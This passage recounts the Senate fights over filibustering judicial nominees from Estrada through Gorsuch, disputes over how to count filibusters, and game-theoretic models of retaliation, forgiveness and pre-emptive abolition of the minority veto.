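Republicans thought the Democrats' filibuster of Estrada was something new. Democrats could point to the filibuster of Abe Fortas in 1968, but senators from both parties had joined it, and the vote to end debate was only 45 to 43, so Fortas may not have had the majority support that Estrada clearly had. In February 2003 the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2003) warned that if the filibuster succeeded, "the political baseline shifts forever." It argued that no later minority would have to fear that blocking a judge this way was unprecedented. This proved correct, and Republicans were the next minority to filibuster judges.

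Filibusters blocked nine more appeals-court nominees over the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *Cloture Attempts on Nominations* lists 21 attempts to end debate on the ten nominees, including seven for Estrada and four for Priscilla Owen of Texas. On the last attempt for each nominee, between 51 and 55 senators voted for cloture. All ten therefore had majority support in the Senate, but none got a confirmation vote in 2003 or 2004.

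In 2005 Republicans, who now held 55 seats, threatened to abolish the filibuster for judges, a move known as the nuclear option. Fourteen senators, seven from each party, stopped them with a written agreement. The seven Democrats promised to filibuster judges only in "extraordinary circumstances," and the seven Republicans promised not to support the nuclear option. The agreement worked because the remaining 48 Republicans were too few to abolish the filibuster, and the remaining 38 members of the Democratic caucus were too few to sustain one. Five of the ten blocked nominees were confirmed, including Owen, by 55 to 43.

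The agreement held for Bush's second Supreme Court nominee, Samuel Alito, though Republicans still count the episode as a grievance. In January 2006 the Senate voted 72 to 25 to end debate on Alito and 58 to 42 to confirm him. At least 14 senators must have voted to end debate and then voted against him. McConnell emphasizes the 25 who tried to block the nomination, and says that no Republican then in the Senate had ever voted to filibuster a Supreme Court nominee.

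### Republicans filibuster Obama's nominees

Obama took office in 2009 with a Democratic Senate. That November, the Senate voted 70 to 29 to end debate on David Hamilton, one of his first appeals-court nominees. In 2011 Republicans blocked Goodwin Liu (52 to 43 in favor of ending debate) and Caitlin Halligan (54 to 45), and in March 2013 they blocked Halligan again (51 to 41). McConnell said they were following the precedent Democrats had set in 2003, "in a much more modest way."

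Republicans also filibustered nominees to the executive branch, sometimes without objecting to the person. In 2011 they blocked Richard Cordray, Obama's choice to run the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because they wanted to change the law that had created the agency, so Obama could not satisfy them by choosing someone else. Harry Reid, the majority leader, complained that Republicans were using nominations to get around the legislative process.

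Reid had opposed the nuclear option in 2005 and called its defeat "my proudest moment as a minority leader." In January 2013 he settled for a smaller change, which cut the debate allowed after cloture to eight hours for most executive nominees and two hours for trial judges. Reid said Republicans had promised in exchange to hold up nominees only in extraordinary circumstances, while McConnell said Reid had promised to make no further rules changes except through the regular procedure.

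Each side soon accused the other of breaking the bargain. About three weeks after it was made, Republicans filibustered Obama's nominee for secretary of defense, the former Republican senator Chuck Hagel, whom the Senate later confirmed. According to Talking Points Memo's *Requiem For The Filibuster*, after Republicans blocked Halligan for the second time, Reid made peace with Jeff Merkley of Oregon, the leading Democratic reformer, and began planning to end the deadlock. They would bring up a series of prominent nominees to draw attention to the obstruction and privately persuade reluctant Democrats to support the nuclear option.

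In July 2013 Reid threatened to use the nuclear option for executive nominees, though he said on television that month, "We're not touching judges." In the Congressional Record's *Recognition of the Minority Leader* (2013), McConnell accused him of trying to justify breaking a "very clear commitment." Republicans let several nominees through, and Reid dropped his threat.

The final dispute was over three vacant seats on the D.C. Circuit. The court had eleven judgeships and eight active judges, four appointed by presidents of each party. In May 2013 the Senate had confirmed Sri Srinivasan to the court by 97 to 0. Obama then nominated three people at once to the remaining seats, and in October and November Republicans blocked all three, starting with Patricia Millett.

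Republicans said that the D.C. Circuit did not need more judges. Charles Grassley of Iowa, their senior member on the Judiciary Committee, said in the Congressional Record (*Nuclear Option*, 2013) that the court received 149 appeals a year for each active judge, compared with a national average of 383. He said Republicans were applying a standard that Democrats had set in 2006, when they used the same argument against Peter Keisler, Bush's nominee to the court.

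Democrats replied that cases about federal regulations are unusually complicated, so the number of appeals is a poor measure of the court's workload. The workload argument had some merit, but it was hard to separate from the politics. McConnell said that Obama's agenda, which could no longer pass Congress, now ran "through the bureaucracy and through the DC Circuit." He also quoted a Democratic senator's promise to fill up the court "one way or another."

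Democrats had generally blocked Bush's nominees one by one, objecting to their records, though Keisler was an exception. Republicans were now refusing to let Obama fill three existing seats with anyone. Republicans did not have the votes to pass a law shrinking the court, as Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out, but they could get the same result while Obama was president by filibustering everyone he chose.

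### The vote of November 21, 2013

On November 21, 2013, Reid used the nuclear option for all nominees except those to the Supreme Court. He accused Republicans of ignoring their promises of January and July, and argued that the Senate had changed its procedures by precedent 18 times in the previous 36 years, under majorities of both parties (Congressional Record, 2013).

The Congressional Research Service's *Majority Cloture for Nominations* records the votes. The first attempt to end debate on Millett, on October 31, had failed by 55 to 38. Reid now used the nuclear option, and the Senate overturned the chair's ruling by 52 to 48. It then voted again on Millett, and 55 to 43 was enough to end debate.

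Three Democrats voted with the Republicans to uphold the chair: Levin, Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Mark Pryor of Arkansas. Levin thought the Republicans were abusing the filibuster and that the rule should change, but he objected to the method. He argued that if a majority could change the rules whenever it liked, no rule would bind it, and later majorities would use the same power on legislation.

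Democrats had kept the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees, but Grassley predicted that a future Republican majority would confirm justices with 51 votes. McConnell told Democrats that they would regret the change, perhaps "a lot sooner than you think."

### Why senators disagreed about the number of filibusters

As his main evidence, Reid said there had been 168 filibusters of nominees in American history, half of them in the four and a half years since Obama took office. McConnell replied that before the D.C. Circuit fight the Senate had confirmed 215 of Obama's judges and rejected two. In July, Orrin Hatch of Utah had gone further, saying in the Congressional Record's *Nominations* (2013) that Democrats had carried out five times as many judicial filibusters by the same point in Bush's presidency.

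These numbers differ so much because Reid was counting attempts to end debate. The Senate keeps no list of filibusters, so people count cloture motions instead. The Congressional Research Service warns against this because a nominee's supporters can file for cloture when there is no filibuster, and opponents can filibuster without anyone filing for cloture. Its own figures vary widely depending on whether one counts all the nominees for whom somebody sought cloture or only those for whom the Senate refused it.

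| Period | Nominations on which senators sought cloture | Nominations on which the Senate ultimately refused it |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–1992 | 12 | 2 |
| 1993–1994 | 12 | 3 |
| 1995–2002 | 11 | 2 |
| 2003–2004 | 14 | 11 |
| 2005–2006 | 18 | 2 |
| 2007–2008 | 1 | 0 |
| 2009–2010 | 21 | 2 |
| 2011–2012 | 33 | 5 |
| January to November 20, 2013 | 21 | 1 |

The first measure shows about twice as much obstruction under Obama as under Bush, with 75 nominations against 38, while the second shows more under Bush, with 13 refusals against 8. But the table leaves out four Obama nominees, including Millett, whom Republicans blocked in late 2013 and the Senate took up again after the rules change. Adding them gives Obama 12 refusals, one fewer than Bush.

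In 2017 Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said that senators had filibustered 68 nominees before Obama took office and 79 during his presidency. These totals match the first column exactly once the four missing cases are added, so Durbin was counting every nominee for whom anyone had sought cloture as filibustered.

Many cloture motions on judicial nominees were not responses to filibusters, at least in the usual sense. In 2012 Democrats filed cloture motions on a long list of trial-court nominees and then withdrew them, and the Senate confirmed most of the nominees almost unanimously, including Gregg Costa by 97 to 2. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Dems' Filibuster Fraud* stresses that the majority leader files nearly all cloture motions, so a majority can raise the count by itself. But a lopsided vote does not prove that the motion was unnecessary. The Senate ended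 debate on Barbara Keenan in 2010 by 99 to 0 and confirmed her by the same margin. Democrats argued in the Congressional Record (2013) that Republicans forced them to go through cloture even for nominees whom nobody opposed, in order to use up the Senate's time.

Cloture counts also miss much obstruction. A leader who expects to lose may never bring the nominee to the floor. Senators sometimes agreed in advance that a nominee would need 60 votes, which gave the minority its veto without a cloture motion. A hostile majority can block a nominee without a filibuster. In 1999 and 2000 the Senate refused cloture on one judicial nominee, Brian Theadore Stewart, whom it soon confirmed by 93 to 5, while sixteen appeals-court nominations lapsed without a hearing. Democrats had a majority in 2007 and 2008 and could leave Bush's nominees waiting in committee, so the single cloture motion in those years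 does not show that the parties had stopped fighting over them.

Confirmation rates avoid some of these problems. Brookings (2012) reports that the Senate confirmed 88 percent of Reagan's appeals-court nominees, 77 percent of Clinton's, 67 percent of George W. Bush's, and 71 percent of Obama's up to December 2012. The rate had therefore declined before Obama took office and did not fall further in his first term. But the fight had spread to the trial courts, where the rate fell from 95 percent under Bush to 78 percent under Obama.

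Nominees also waited longer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Circuit and District Court Nominations During President Obama’s First Six Years* reports that, among confirmed appeals-court judges, Bush's had the longest mean wait, 367 days, and Obama's had the longest median wait, 228 days. The median under Reagan had been 37 days. The mean and median probably rank Bush and Obama differently because a few of Bush's judges waited for years, which raises the mean much more than the median.

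Reid was right that confirming a nominee had come to take much more time and work, and McConnell was right that Republicans had permanently blocked few of Obama's judges. Neither fact shows whether abolishing the veto was justified.

### What changed after 2013

The Senate confirmed judges much faster in the year after the vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had confirmed 76.5 percent of Obama's trial court nominees by the end of 2013, the lowest share for any of the last four two-term presidents at that point. A year later the share was 92.6 percent, the second highest. Vacancies fell from 9.5 percent of judgeships to 3.9 percent on the appeals courts, and from 11.1 percent to 4.9 percent on the trial courts.

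Some of this might have happened anyway, since Democrats knew they could lose the Senate in the 2014 elections and had reason to hurry. In *Nuclear Fallout*, Boyd, Lynch and Madonna compared Obama's nominees before and after the change and found that the later ones were confirmed more often and more quickly. But in *The "Nuclear Option" Has Fizzled, Again*, Ba, Cmehil-Warn and Sullivan (2021) examined the rules changes that majorities of both parties had made to speed up nominations and found "no demonstrable effect" on judges. They attribute the delays more to opportunism than to partisan obstruction, and find that the Senate moves faster when it sets legislation aside early in a president's term and works only on judgeships.

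The findings may differ partly because the studies cover different periods. Boyd and colleagues examined one president whose party controlled the Senate and was in a rush. The new precedent also left opponents many ways to delay nominations, because it did not shorten the wait before a cloture vote or the debate afterward, and the tighter limits the Senate had adopted in January 2013 expired at the end of 2014.

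It is less clear whether the change made judges more ideological. In theory it should have, because a president who needs 51 votes rather than 60 often no longer has to satisfy any senators from the other party. *Filibuster Change and Judicial Appointments* models this argument formally and adds that sitting judges who hope for promotion should start to signal different views, because different senators now decide their chances. It reports statistically significant shifts in the characteristics of judges after 2013. However, Boyd and colleagues found that Obama's later nominees were not significantly more liberal than his earlier ones.

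One possible reason is that the Democrats had removed only one of the vetoes. Good Authority's *How the partial death of the filibuster will shape the federal courts* notes that they left the blue slip in place, so Republican senators could still stall nominees from their own states. Obama may therefore have kept choosing people those senators would accept.

The evidence from later years is more suggestive but harder to interpret. *Going Nuclear* used event listings from 1993 to 2020 to identify nominees with ties to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. After 2013, those ties raised an appeals-court nominee's probability of confirmation by about 20 percent. But many of these nominees must have been President Trump's, and they faced a Republican Senate. They would probably have done well under most rules, although a 60-vote requirement would have been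 much harder to meet.

Party-line voting had increased well before the Senate changed its rules in 2013, so the change can't have started it. The Senate confirmed Breyer with 87 votes in 1994 and Alito with 58 in 2006, and the three best-known appeals-court nominees from the 2005 compromise got between 53 and 56. The rules change may still have made party-line voting more rigid. Two Republicans, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, voted with the Democrats on November 21, 2013, to reconsider Millett's nomination. Minutes later, after the Democrats had lowered the number of votes needed to end debate, both voted against ending debate on her nomination. Those votes could have been a protest against the rules change, so they are weak evidence of a lasting effect.

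### Garland and Gorsuch

After Republicans won the Senate in the 2014 elections, the lower cloture threshold that Democrats had set no longer helped their party, because Republicans could decline to hold votes on the president's nominees. The Congressional Research Service found that in 2016 the Senate confirmed only nine appeals-court and trial judges, the lowest total for a two-term president's eighth year since 1952.

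Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, and within hours McConnell said the Senate would leave the seat for the next president to fill. Obama nominated Merrick Garland, whom the Senate had confirmed to the D.C. Circuit in 1997 by 76 to 23 after an eighteen-month wait. Republicans held no hearing and no vote. They blocked the nomination through the majority's control of the Senate schedule, a different kind of veto from the filibuster.

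McConnell cited the Democrats' own words as justification. Joe Biden had proposed a similar standard for election years when he chaired the Judiciary Committee, and Chuck Schumer of New York, who was the Democratic leader by 2017, had later expanded on it. This was a weaker precedent than the one Republicans had cited for their filibusters, because Democrats had blocked ten of Bush's appeals-court nominees, while Biden and Schumer had only described what they thought the Senate should do.

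Durbin's claim that such a refusal had "never" happened before is too sweeping if it means only that a nominee failed to get a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Appointment Process* (2018) counts 162 nominations to the Court up to 2017, of which 44 failed. The Senate voted down only 12 of these, and nearly all the others ended when the president withdrew them or the Senate postponed, tabled or ignored them. The refusal was unusual because Republicans announced it before there was a nominee and applied it to anyone Obama might choose, as they had done with the D.C. Circuit seats.

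Trump won the election and nominated Neil Gorsuch, an appeals-court judge from Colorado. Most Democrats opposed ending debate. Schumer said that Gorsuch had avoided questions about his judicial philosophy and had a record of siding with corporations. He also said that what Republicans had done to Garland was "worse than a filibuster." Democrats offered to meet with Republicans and Trump to find a nominee who could win 60 votes. McConnell pointed out that Democrats had changed the rule in 2013 instead of the nominee.

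On April 6, 2017, after Republicans failed to get the 60 votes needed to end debate on Gorsuch's nomination, McConnell used the nuclear option, as Reid had in 2013. The chair ruled that the 2013 precedent did not cover Supreme Court nominations, and the Senate overturned the ruling by 52 to 48. No Republican opposed the move, whereas three Democrats had opposed Reid's. The Senate Press Gallery (2017) recorded two attempts by Democrats to delay the vote, both of which failed 48 to 52 along party lines. The Senate then ended debate by 55 to 45 and confirmed Gorsuch the next day.

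### Two histories of the same events

In the Republican account, Democrats started each escalation. They turned confirmations into ideological fights over Bork and Thomas, while Republicans responded by voting overwhelmingly for Ginsburg and Breyer and refusing to filibuster Paez and Berzon. Democrats then introduced the systematic filibuster of appeals-court nominees in 2003 and tried to filibuster Alito. When Republicans filibustered appeals-court nominees on a smaller scale, Democrats abolished the filibuster for such nominees, although the Senate had confirmed nearly all of Obama's judges. Republicans allowed votes on Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan for the Supreme Court, but Democrats later tried to stop Gorsuch with the first successful party-line filibuster of a nominee to that court.

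On this view, the Senate's treatment of Garland fit its tradition of letting the majority decide on judges. McConnell says the majority was expressing its will both when it chose not to consider Garland and when it supported Gorsuch. The principle is coherent, but Republicans did not follow it between 2011 and 2013, when they used the filibuster to block nominees whom a majority supported.

Democrats' account of the conflict begins with Clinton nominees who waited years for hearings that never came. In this account, Democrats filibustered ten of Bush's nominees over what they saw as extreme records or withheld information, but confirmed many others. Republicans then made delay routine, forced cloture votes even on nominees nobody opposed, and refused to let Obama fill seats on one court. Democrats ended the filibuster for most nominees only after two agreements had failed, and they kept it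 for the Supreme Court. Republicans later held a Supreme Court seat empty for a year, and when Democrats objected to the Republican nominee for it, Republicans ended the filibuster for that court too.

This history also depends on the principle that a president's nominees should get a hearing and a vote unless senators have a serious objection to them personally. Democrats had not always followed that principle either. They left some of Bush's nominees waiting in committee in 2001 and 2002, and they opposed Keisler, arguing that the court had too little work.

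Schumer conceded in the Gorsuch debate that there was "blame on both sides," though he thought Republicans deserved more of it. He listed several possible starting points for the conflict, including the Bork nomination, the obstruction of Clinton's judges and the filibusters under Bush, and said that senators "could argue endlessly" about which was right.

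## Why retaliation led to escalation instead of restoring restraint

Both parties said they were retaliating for earlier offenses. Retaliation can protect restraint, because a party has a selfish reason not to block its opponents' judges if it expects its own to be blocked in return. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose, shows fairly precisely when this works and suggests several reasons why it failed in the Senate.

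### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor puts two suspects in separate cells and offers them the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did.

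In the Senate version of this game, one round lasts long enough for each party to spend some time in the minority. While in the minority, a party cooperates by using its veto sparingly and defects by blocking everything it can. The four payoffs below use the letters and names from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Their values are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a blocked judge is worth to a party.

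| Payoff to a party | What happens | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| T, the temptation | It blocks all it can while the other party holds back | 5 |
| R, the reward | Both parties hold back | 4 |
| P, the punishment | Both parties block all they can | 1 |
| S, the sucker's payoff | It holds back while the other party blocks all it can | 0 |

The dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for blocking a restrained opponent, R for mutual restraint, P for mutual blocking, and S for restraint against an obstructive opponent. Suppose these payoffs are 5, 4, 1 and 0. If the parties play only once, each does better by blocking, whether its opponent is restrained (5 instead of 4) or obstructive (1 instead of 0). Both therefore block, and each gets 1 when mutual restraint would have given it 4.

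Repetition can change this, because a party that blocks today may be punished for it later. How much the later punishment matters depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a point in the next round is worth now. For a party with a δ of 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now. The mathematician John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that δ can also represent the probability of a next round.

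Suppose each party will hold back until the other one blocks, and will then block forever. A party can compare its options as follows:

1. If it keeps holding back, it gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total.
2. If it blocks now, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ).
3. Holding back is at least as good as blocking when δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the values in the table, the party needs a δ of at least (5−4)/(5−1), or 0.25, so even a fairly impatient party will hold back. If the temptation rises from 5 to 7, the minimum δ becomes (7−4)/(7−1), or 0.5. A party with a δ of 0.4 would then start blocking, even though it is as patient as before and retaliation is just as severe. The temptation might rise because courts are deciding more of the questions the party cares about, or because the party finds the other side's nominees harder to accept.

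Even when the condition holds, restraint can last but is not guaranteed to. Under the folk theorem in game theory, sufficiently patient players can settle into any amount of cooperation, including none. If each party expects the other to block forever, neither gains by holding back alone. So the payoffs do not determine which pattern the parties settle into, and a lot depends on what they have come to expect of each other.

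### Tit-for-tat and misread moves

Permanent retaliation is a drastic way to enforce restraint, and senators have not practiced it. Republicans voted to end debate on Richard Paez and Marsha Berzon in 2000 even though they were still angry about Robert Bork. Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in the early 1980s by inviting game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won that tournament and then a second one with 63 entries, even though Axelrod had told the entrants how the first had gone.

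Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates immediately, goes back to cooperating as soon as the other side does, and is easy for opponents to understand. However, it does badly when players sometimes misread each other. Suppose both parties follow tit-for-tat, and in one round Democrats cooperate but Republicans think they defected:

1. In the next round, Republicans defect to pay Democrats back. Democrats cooperate, because Republicans cooperated last time.
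2. In the round after that, Democrats defect to pay Republicans back. Republicans cooperate, because Democrats have just done so.
3. Republicans now defect again, and the parties keep taking turns until another mistake breaks the pattern. That mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both of them defecting at once.

Neither party wanted this conflict, and both follow a rule of never striking first. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander 1985) shows that in a long enough game, two players who follow tit-for-tat but occasionally make mistakes do no better on average than two players who choose at random, even if the mistakes are very rare. With the illustrative values, each party's average falls from 4 points a round to 2.5.

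Computer tournaments with errors support this. In one where each move had a 10 percent chance of being altered, tit-for-tat finished sixth out of 21, behind a version that retaliates only after two defections in a row. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) also found that tit-for-tat did rather poorly in such a tournament, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners did well. People react similarly. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*) found that accidents reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and that generosity helped. They had in mind accidents such as a network failure that keeps someone from answering an email.

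Ambiguous moves in the Senate were rarely accidents, but opponents still had to guess the motive. When sixteen appeals-court nominations lapsed without a hearing in 1999 and 2000, Democrats could not easily tell whether the committee was slow, disliked particular nominees, or was saving the seats for the next president. In 2013, Democrats did not believe Republicans' argument about the D.C. Circuit's workload.

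### How much forgiveness is safe

A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other side cooperates, and also after a randomly chosen fraction of the other side's defections. One such act of forgiveness is enough to stop a chain of retaliation that began with a mistake.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who forgives defection too often invites exploitation. The highest safe rate of forgiveness is the smaller of (2R−S−T)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Molander with this formula and say that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later rediscovered it.

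Each of these fractions is the rate of forgiveness at which one way of taking advantage does exactly as well as cooperating. The first applies to a party that defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains T−R at first but loses R−S in the next round unless the other side forgives it, and at this rate the gain and the expected loss cancel out. The second applies to a party that always defects, getting T whenever the other side forgives it and P otherwise.

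| In the illustrative example (R = 4, P = 1, S = 0) | T = 5 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ at which permanent retaliation protects restraint | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Highest forgiveness that makes a single defection unprofitable | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Highest forgiveness that makes constant defection unprofitable | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Highest safe rate of forgiveness | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The same rise in temptation that makes restraint harder to protect also cuts the safe rate of forgiveness from 3/4 to 1/4. This formula applies when players care about the future as much as the present. If they discount the future, the safe rate is even lower, at 1/6 when T is 7 and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

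In Nowak and Sigmund's computer simulation, a forgiving strategy won, but only after tit-for-tat had driven out constant defection. The simulation started with 99 randomly chosen strategies and one close to tit-for-tat, and successful strategies spread at the expense of the others. At first, the strategy closest to constant defection seemed likely to take over. When there were few strategies left to exploit, the tit-for-tat strategy grew and drove it out. A generous strategy then replaced tit-for-tat. It forgave about one defection in three, which matches the formula's result for the payoffs they used (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25 percent for these payoffs, but this appears to be an arithmetic error.

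Results like these depend on which strategies are competing. When Nowak and Sigmund let strategies also depend on their own last move, generous tit-for-tat lost its lead to a rule that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied a game with errors in which players take turns moving, which is closer to how parties alternate in the majority. They found a stable cooperative outcome in which a forgiving strategy was the most common, but constant defection and permanent retaliation were also stable.

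Senators tried forgiveness, as in the votes on Paez and Berzon, the 2005 agreement and the bargain of January 2013, but the conflict resumed each time. We would expect this if the temptation had grown and the safe rate of forgiveness had fallen, but also if some senators had been acting in bad faith. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without knowing the payoffs.

### How both sides can believe they are only retaliating

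Tit-for-tat copies the last move, so it can prolong a conflict but cannot make it worse than the original offense. The Senate's conflict, however, escalated from delayed hearings to the abolition of the filibuster for nominees.

Small differences in how each side counts offenses could cause retaliation to escalate. For illustration, suppose each party retaliates in exact proportion but counts the other's offenses as 20 percent worse than the other party does. If Democrats block 10 nominees, Republicans count that as 12 and block 12 in return. Democrats count those as 14.4, and after four replies the number has more than doubled. In the real dispute the gap was far wider than 20 percent, because Harry Reid was counting attempts to end debate and Mitch McConnell was counting judges who had failed to win confirmation.

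Chafetz and Pozen (2018), in *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, explain why such disagreements are so hard to settle. They distinguish destroying a norm by openly flouting it, as President Franklin Roosevelt did when he ran for a third term, from decomposing it. Politicians decompose a norm by repeatedly reinterpreting it, claiming to comply each time, until it no longer constrains them. Chafetz and Pozen think decomposition is much more common. Politicians who fear disapproval try to present their conduct as consistent with past practice, while their opponents call it unprecedented. Both descriptions involve a selective reading of history, and both can be plausible.

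The filibuster is one of Chafetz and Pozen's main examples. They write that senators used it as a last resort for most of the Senate's history. Members of both parties kept condemning "excessive" filibusters long after filibusters had become routine. By then, many separate decisions by many senators had changed their idea of what counted as excessive, and the norm had nearly collapsed. They offer this account as an illustration and say they have not done the historical work needed to prove it, though the growth in cloture motions since the 1960s is consistent with it.

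Norms can also weaken because people become more willing to make exceptions. Chafetz and Pozen point out that President Obama grew more willing to stretch executive power on the theory that unprecedented obstruction by congressional Republicans justified it. An exception for retaliation especially damages a norm of restraint. A senator can sincerely support the norm and still break it on the grounds that the other side broke it first. If both parties accept this exception but disagree about who started it, both can keep breaking a norm they believe in.

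Chafetz and Pozen argue that gradual reinterpretation can be more worrying than open defiance. Roosevelt's third and fourth terms were an obvious breach, and the country soon responded with the Twenty-Second Amendment, which limits presidents to two terms. Filibusters grew more common gradually, with no single breach that obviously called for a response. The response came only in 2013, when Senate Democrats abolished the filibuster for most nominations without Republican support.

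### Why abolition is not ordinary retaliation

After a party filibusters in revenge, either side can still go back to using the veto sparingly. Once a majority abolishes the veto, that is possible only if a later majority restores it, and that majority would be giving up its own power without any assurance that its opponents would do the same. Republicans objected bitterly to the 2013 vote that lowered the threshold for ending debate on most nominations, yet they kept the lower threshold after they won the Senate and extended it to Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

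Even a party that would rather keep the veto can be better off abolishing it. Suppose the current majority would gain G by abolishing the veto now and lose L later, when it is in the minority and has no veto. If it trusted the next majority to keep the veto, it would abolish it only if G > L. But if the next majority would abolish the veto anyway with probability p, the current majority expects to lose pL even if it holds back. Abolishing the veto first adds only (1−p)L to its expected losses, so it is better off doing so when G > (1−p)L.

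With illustrative values of G = 4 and L = 6, the calculation looks like this:

| Chance that the next majority would abolish anyway (p) | Expected loss added by abolishing first, (1−p)L | Net gain from abolishing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 |
| 1/6 | 5 | −1 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

Once p exceeds 1/3, the majority is suspicious enough that it will abolish the veto even without a grievance, and even though it would prefer that both parties keep it.

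Each party's decision to keep or abolish the veto depends on what it expects the other to do. If both expect the veto to survive, both have a reason to keep it, and if both expect it to go, both have a reason to abolish it first. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. This resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if unsure of the other. The problem goes away if the hunters choose in turn, because the second can see what the first has done. Senate majorities also act in turn, but the turns do not end, so a majority that has seen its opponents hold back still has to guess whether they will do so next time.

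Threats can therefore backfire. When a minority threatens to answer abolition by going further, it raises L, which should deter the majority. But if the majority concludes that its opponents intend to go further anyway, the same threat raises p. Charles Grassley's warning in 2013 that a future Republican majority would confirm justices with 51 votes could have had either effect on Democrats. They already had some reason to think p was well above zero, because Republicans had threatened in 2005 to abolish the filibuster for judges.

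The minority can reason in a similar way, which game theorists call backward induction. If two players know which round is the last, they will both defect in it, since nobody can retaliate afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, because cooperating cannot change what happens in the last one, and so on back to the beginning. A minority that is certain to lose its veto in two years likewise gains nothing by saving it. But people do not usually take the argument this far. In long games with a fixed number of rounds, they behave much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the last few rounds.

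### When one party has less to fear

Retaliation deters only if the injured side can do comparable harm. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine formalize this idea in *Democracy by Deterrence*, modeling two parties that can tilt the election rules in their own favor, with legal limits on how far each may go. If restraint breaks down, each party tilts the rules as far as the law allows, so the limits determine how bad a breakdown would be for each. Both parties can credibly threaten to punish each other when their limits are roughly equal. But if the limits heavily favor one party, that party has more to gain from hardball and less to fear from retaliation, so deterrence fails.

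In the repeated game, this raises P, the favored party's payoff from mutual defection. If P were 3 for that party instead of 1, with T at 5, the lowest δ that sustains restraint would double from 0.25 to 0.5. If P were 4, the same as its payoff from mutual restraint, the party would lose nothing when restraint broke down, and no amount of patience would keep it from defecting.

Helmke and colleagues say that such inequality arises when some social groups are more exposed than others to lawful manipulation and those groups vote heavily for one party. American legislators may not write laws that target people by party, race or income, but they may draw districts that weaken urban voters' influence, require photo identification, or bar former felons from voting. Kroeger says in the University of Rochester's *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* that the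 party with more support from white voters, currently the Republicans, therefore has more legal scope to disenfranchise its opponents' supporters. If race and party were less closely linked, Republicans would gain less from these tactics and deterrence would work better.

Helmke and colleagues' model is meant for countries where politicians mostly obey the constitution, since legal limits do little to restrain a party that ignores the law. They support the model with state-level data on gerrymandering and voting rights, but do not claim to have ruled out other explanations.

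They do not apply the model to the filibuster, which fits it less well. In their earlier essay, Helmke and Paine class the filibuster as a rule that limits what a majority can do, rather than one that affects who wins elections. Any 41 senators can use it, whatever their party. Under the model, restraint over the filibuster should have lasted longer than it did, because the legal opportunities are equal.

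Equal rules can benefit one party more than the other. A party that is content with existing law loses less from mutual blocking than one with many bills to pass, and a party that expects to hold the Senate most of the time has less need of a minority veto. But the filibusters over judges show no obvious imbalance of this kind. Each party blocked the other's nominees when in the minority, and each abolished part of the filibuster when in the majority. Misreading and pre-emption explain that pattern more easily than unequal legal powers do.

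### Where the models fit the Senate poorly

Treating each party as a single player ignores disagreement within it, and seven Republicans were enough to save the filibuster for judges in 2005. The p in the pre-emption condition is therefore the chance that nearly all the senators in a future majority will agree to act, which may be much lower than one would expect from their leader's speeches.

Restraint in using the veto also requires more people to cooperate than restraint in abolishing it. A single senator can cause delay by objecting, so nearly everyone in the minority must hold back, whereas a handful of dissenters in the majority can prevent abolition. This may partly explain why restraint in using the veto eroded decades before restraint in abolishing it did.

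Leaders also cannot make reliable promises for their party. In July 2013 Reid said that Democrats were not changing the filibuster for judicial nominees, and in November they did. A Republican who had believed him would have underestimated the chance that Democrats would weaken the filibuster, and one who later remembered the episode would have had reason to raise that estimate.

Control of the Senate does not alternate at regular intervals. To repay Democrats in kind for the filibusters of 2003, Republicans had to be in the minority under a Democratic president, which did not happen until 2009. If a party discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a penalty six years away matters only about 53 percent as much as an immediate one. Long and unpredictable delays make retaliation a weak deterrent, even when both parties remember every grievance.

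Frequent changes in Senate control are a harder problem for the theory. A majority that expects to be in the minority soon should be more careful about abolishing a veto. Yet Helmke and Paine note that the Senate has changed hands far more often in the past four decades than during most of the early and mid-twentieth century. Majorities abolished the filibuster for nominees when they were most likely to need it again. The pre-emption condition fits this only if G or p rose enough to outweigh the greater risk of losing power. That is possible, since a party that expects a short time in control may be in more of a hurry to fill judgeships, but the model did not predict such a rise.

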